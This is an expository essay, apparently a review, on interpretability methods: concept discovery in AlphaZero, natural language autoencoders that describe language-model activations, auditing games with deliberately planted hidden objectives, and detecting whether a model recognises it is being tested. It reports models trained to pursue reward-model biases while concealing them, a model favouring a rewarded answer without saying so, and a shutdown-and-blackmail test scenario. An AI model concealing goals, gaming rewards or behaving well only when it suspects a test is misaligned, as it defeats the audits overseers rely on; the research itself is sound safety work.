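Even if a direction were unique, researchers would still have to work out what concept it represents. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop move as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, with some exploitation of tactical weaknesses. This description would fit a large share of the good moves in chess. They also calculated how the direction relates to labelled concepts and found strong links with space and recapturing. These links help show how the concept relates to familiar ones, but if it is new, they will leave out the new part.

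New concepts are therefore harder to check. McGrath and colleagues could score a probe for king safety because Stockfish computes king safety for every position. If AlphaZero has a concept that people lack, there are no labels for it and no program that detects it in a position. Schut and colleagues have to use AlphaZero's own preferences instead, which the concept is supposed to explain.

Like a motif, a concept has to hold beyond the positions used to find it. Someone who says that AlphaZero plays to restrict its opponent's pieces is predicting how it will play in positions that have not arisen yet. Even if that prediction succeeds on four prototypes, or on a thousand similar ones, it may not hold in a different kind of position.

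### What prediction, intervention and teaching can rule out

Each of the tests above can reveal a different flaw in a concept explanation. If a direction stops separating good lines from bad ones on new positions, it probably reflected a coincidence in the examples used to find it. Prediction is most useful on positions where rival explanations predict different results. In the invented example, this would be a line in which White's pieces become active while Black's remain active. If the line still scores high along AlphaZero's direction, "make your opponent passive" is the wrong description.

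Intervention tests whether the network uses the direction. The puzzle experiment provides some evidence that it does for named strategic themes, where the correct moves are known. The experiment would be harder to run on a discovered concept, because without labels it is unclear which moves should result from adding the direction.

Changing the position itself would alter other concepts too, as removing a piece does. McGrath and colleagues point out, for example, that if a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may produce a state that never occurs in play, which may make the network's output meaningless. Pálsson also cites experiments in which using probes to remove a concept from a network left part of the concept in place and sometimes removed other useful information.

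Teaching tests whether the examples share something that a learner can apply to new cases, even if nobody has a name for it. That makes it the most natural test for a concept that people lack. But a learner who finds AlphaZero's moves may have learned a different idea that leads to the same moves. After the bishop puzzle, one player might conclude that they should provoke pawn moves near the enemy king, and another that they should delay a natural developing move. Both would now find the bishop move. Finding out which player had learned AlphaZero's concept, if either had, would require a position where the two ideas lead to different moves.

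## Sentences that describe a network's internal state: natural language autoencoders

After Schut and colleagues found a direction in AlphaZero's activations, they still had to work out how to describe it. A *natural language autoencoder* generates the description in English, without anyone having to define a concept or label examples first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it to examine Anthropic's language models before release. Such descriptions did not help CHIVE's observers predict the effects of edited prompts, but the method's developers mainly want it to suggest explanations that people can then test.

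### From an activation to text and back

The method uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short snippets about it. The *reconstructor* computes an activation from the snippets alone, without access to the original activation or prompt.

At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because language models don't normally receive their own activations as input words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text excerpts and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one was cut off. The verbalizer learned to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to compute the activations from the guesses. The two were then trained together on new activations. The verbalizer received a higher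 reward when the reconstruction was closer to the original activation, and the reconstructor's weights were updated to reduce the difference between them. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial writing style.

If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* its reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the *fraction of variance explained* is

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖².

This fraction is the *r*² from the probe experiments, computed for a whole activation instead of one concept. If always predicting the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The first stage of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

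The text can score well without being true, or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text turned into gibberish while the score rose.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. In their example, the first clause of a description lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", which helps the reconstructor find the state. The second clause interprets the state as a decision to soften bad news. This is a claim about what the state does, which reconstruction cannot test. If the second clause changes the reconstruction, its credit depends on how close the result is to the original activation, not on whether the clause is true.

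Here is an invented case in which the activation has only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | What should happen if we suppress the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on "sorry" and "unfortunately" | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.04 | No prediction |
| The same, and the model is deciding to soften bad news | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.01 | Bad news becomes blunter |
| The same, and the model is estimating the reader's social class | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.01 | The reply adapts less to the reader's class |

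The last two descriptions get the same score, although at most one of them is right. A researcher could tell them apart by suppressing the state and reading the model's replies, because each description implies a different change in the replies.

The Texas experiment from the first section is an intervention of this kind. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran it on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To trace how the model arrived at "Austin", they built a more readable replacement for part of the network, with 30 million features. In the replacement, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". They identified the features for California by analyzing a sentence about Oakland in the same way. They then swapped Texas for California in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and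 activating the California ones.

The explanation predicted the new answer, "Sacramento", before anyone ran the experiment, and the prediction could have been wrong. A reconstruction score doesn't test an explanation in this way. Šekrst and Geld point out that "the Lone Star State" might identify the model's internal state for Texas just as well as "the state where Dallas is", but only the second phrase explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

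Interventions also have limits. The features are part of a replacement model that copies the original imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut to "Austin" alongside the route through Texas. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An autoencoder, by contrast, produces a fluent description of any activation at the layer it was built for, even when the description is wrong.

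### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports the objection, at least for claims about the input text. The researchers trained two autoencoders on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses, and the other from guesses they had told Claude to make false. The first ended up explaining 0.70 of the variance and the second 0.68. A judge model found 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second one's.

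Even in the false guesses, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text still reached 0.67. A description can therefore identify an internal state mostly through a small accurate part, even when the rest is wrong.

In a companion experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. It disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds of training. The length of each description was limited, and a sentence that never changes can't help distinguish one activation from another. This slightly weakens the picture of a second clause that contributes nothing, since training tends to remove useless words. But the false claims in the other experiment survived, perhaps because they were related to the text in a way the reconstructor could learn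 to use.

The autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about a text's theme are plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Its fraction of variance explained is 0.61, lower than that of the small autoencoder whose claims were almost all false. The two differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but ranking them by reconstruction would favor the less accurate one.

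Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar split within single training runs on Qwen3-8B. They wrote tests with known answers, such as the period when a book was published. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating a book's period or a plausible technique for a maths problem the model had just solved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may help reconstruction less than other details, which then replace it.

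### Editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof either, and they support their case studies with other evidence. One case study concerns a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it starts the second line. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 does the same.

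To test this, the researchers edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat").

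This is evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence of a plan, because adding a direction associated with "mouse" might make the word more likely anywhere. The second experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations at the end of the reward instruction. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and changing the activations randomly had less effect. The edit included neither "odd" nor any number, so it can't have worked by promoting a particular word.

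Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures the model's latent belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but argue that the added difference may act like a new instruction in the prompt. A representation of the task's instructions, or a disposition towards certain answers, could respond as a belief would. The effect is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

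Still, editing can help test the second clause of a description. Šekrst and Geld propose changing only that clause. If the reconstruction stays the same, its score doesn't support the clause. If the reconstruction changes, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model behaves as the clause predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want descriptions to list the two kinds of claim separately and mark untested claims about a state's role as hypotheses.

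### Deleting claims one at a time

The score might still offer some protection against errors if the reconstructor relies more on true claims than on false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions by the Opus 4.6 autoencoder into claims and compare each with the input text. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the description included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The researchers then deleted claims one by one and measured the change in reconstruction error.

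On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were so noisy that the reconstructor is at most a weak check on a single claim. Šekrst and Geld think the ordering reflects how close a claim is to the text instead of whether it is true. The wrong chronicle fits this reading because it points to the right subject. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, though we would expect it to fall if the score meaningfully penalized them.

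The more important limit is that all these claims were about the input, so anyone can check them by reading it. Nobody deleted a claim about what the model was doing with the input. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which also judges descriptions claim by claim, excludes the model's later computation from its definition of faithfulness. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding verifiable claims that were true, but that reward doesn't apply to unverifiable claims either. The reward could make a description more misleading, because a reader who finds the checkable claims correct will tend to trust the rest.

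Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text, and treating the result as a source of hypotheses. This worked well when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies still in the original language. These examples confirmed the hypothesis independently of the descriptions that had suggested it.

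Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, is less cautious. In one heading, Anthropic promises an understanding of "what Claude thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld's main objection to the researchers' own advice is that it works best where it is least needed. Training data can confirm a suspicion about Russian replies but may contain no record of a hidden goal.

### Planted behaviours and auditing games

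Researchers can train a hidden trait into a model and keep a record of it. In an *auditing game*, investigators who don't know the trait try to find it. Researchers can then check the findings against their record, although it specifies a behaviour and not the computation behind it.

A common objection is that a verbalizer might reproduce the text around an activation without reading anything else from it, as *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Some researchers therefore use models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Before the model starts its reply, the text is the same whatever the word is, so a description that includes the word at that point must depend on the activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders to the difference between the activations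 of such a model and those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. The method did worse than the best existing methods at detecting models in which training on a narrow task had caused broad misbehaviour.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues set a harder problem by training a language model to give the responses it predicted a *reward model* would score highly, and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model is the program that scores a language model's responses during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human investigators found the hidden objective.

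Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of this model to an automated investigator. The model's trainers had first used documents about an invented Oxford study to teach it that reward models have 52 particular biases. They had then trained it to act on 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The investigator had to discover that the model had learned that these behaviours exploited errors in reward models. With an autoencoder, it could do so without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. The autoencoder started as a copy of the model trained on the invented documents, though it never trained on them itself.

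This is a better test than reconstruction, because the investigator could have been wrong about a fact that somebody else had recorded. But it only partly tests the explanation. Descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases" show that the model represented the idea while writing a recipe, but they don't show that the idea caused it to include chocolate. The autoencoder also didn't help the investigator find more of the individual behaviours. The result depended on the layer too. An autoencoder for a later layer described specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

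### When success depends on how the trait was planted

AuditBench extends these games to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 traits in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each trait in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways, one more effective than the other. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. These are its average success rates with some of the tools.

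| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start of a reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. AuditBench came out before natural language autoencoders, but it includes five other tools that read or change activations. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest.

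A tool can succeed by exposing traces of a model's training. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the investigator had it write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training data presumably had. The investigator then found the trait in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training, while none of the tools that use activations helped. The model of Marks and colleagues had also learned from documents, the kind of training that AuditBench found easiest to detect, and some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the invented Oxford study. Its motive may therefore have been easier to uncover than one that arose without documents describing it.

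A failure can also be the investigator's fault. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a useful clue, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A success rate therefore measures both the tool and the investigator using it.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the effect of the training method from that of the trait's strength. They trained small models to have three harmless traits, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Within each family, they adjusted the training until the models showed the trait about equally often. They then looked for the trait using activation oracles, which answer questions about activations.

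| How the model acquired the trait | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Changes to the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

*Preference training* shows a model pairs of responses and teaches it to favour one of each pair. The method in the second row is closest to how a trait might arise in ordinary development, and the oracle found the trait there about a quarter as often as it did on average with direct training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data is unnatural in style and leaves traces that tools can detect. A model that imitates another learns the trait from more ordinary text. Their models have only about a billion weights, so the figures may not hold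 for larger ones. But the differences can't be due to some models showing the trait more often.

The record of what trainers planted can be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented trait on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, that result may be correct because there is little to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should also check whether a model with a planted behaviour has kept its general abilities, since a damaged model is a poor guide to a capable one. Most of the earlier work it reviews measured little beyond how often the planted behaviour appears.

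### "The model believes it is being tested"

Developers especially want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, it declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the autoencoder's descriptions of its internal state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

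Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no independent record of the model's belief, so they changed conditions that ought to affect it. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random positions and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description mentioned an evaluation. Of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, 2 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The share of aware transcripts rose when the researchers pushed the activations towards a direction for "being tested" and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same, though several of the drops could be due to chance.

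These results show that something in the activations differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would differ in the same way, much as several directions could fit AlphaZero's preferences equally well. Some of the descriptions that counted as showing awareness of a test support their point. One reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known programming benchmark. A model can recognise the style of a benchmark question without concluding that anyone is testing it.

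The blackmail test allows a partial comparison, because the model sometimes did write that it suspected a test. The descriptions showed this awareness less often than the model's own words did. Sampling only 50 positions from a long reply explains some of the gap, but even descriptions of positions right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. A lack of such descriptions is therefore poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

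Asking the model directly wouldn't establish whether it already suspected a test, since it might answer dishonestly or form the suspicion only when asked. Researchers could instead train a model to treat certain prompts as tests, but a tool that found this planted suspicion might still miss one that arose in ordinary training.

Among the tests with known answers, those about misleading hints come closest to this question. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a description could reveal that a hint had caused a model's wrong answer. They could establish that the hint was the cause by removing it. None of their improvements to the autoencoder clearly raised its score on this test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. However, Denamganaï's probe detected the effect of a hint in activations, so activations can contain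 at least some of this information even when the description does not.

A more informative experiment on whether a model suspects it is being tested would vary a prompt's format separately from the evidence that it is a test. Researchers could give the model a benchmark-style question with convincing signs that it came from a customer, and an ordinary request with convincing signs that it was a test. Descriptions that mentioned a test only for the benchmark-style question would reflect its format. If they mentioned one only for the ordinary request, the claim that the model believes it is being tested would be more credible, although a state that merely registers evidence of testing would give the same result.

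To test an explanation by intervention, researchers would also need a prediction as definite as "Sacramento". If they replace a model's representation of Texas with one of California, its answer to a question about the state capital should change from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A belief about being tested has no such fixed consequence. A model may refuse to blackmail the engineer whether or not it suspects a test. If removing the suspicion did lead to blackmail, researchers would still have to show that they had removed only the suspicion, and not the model's reluctance to do harm.
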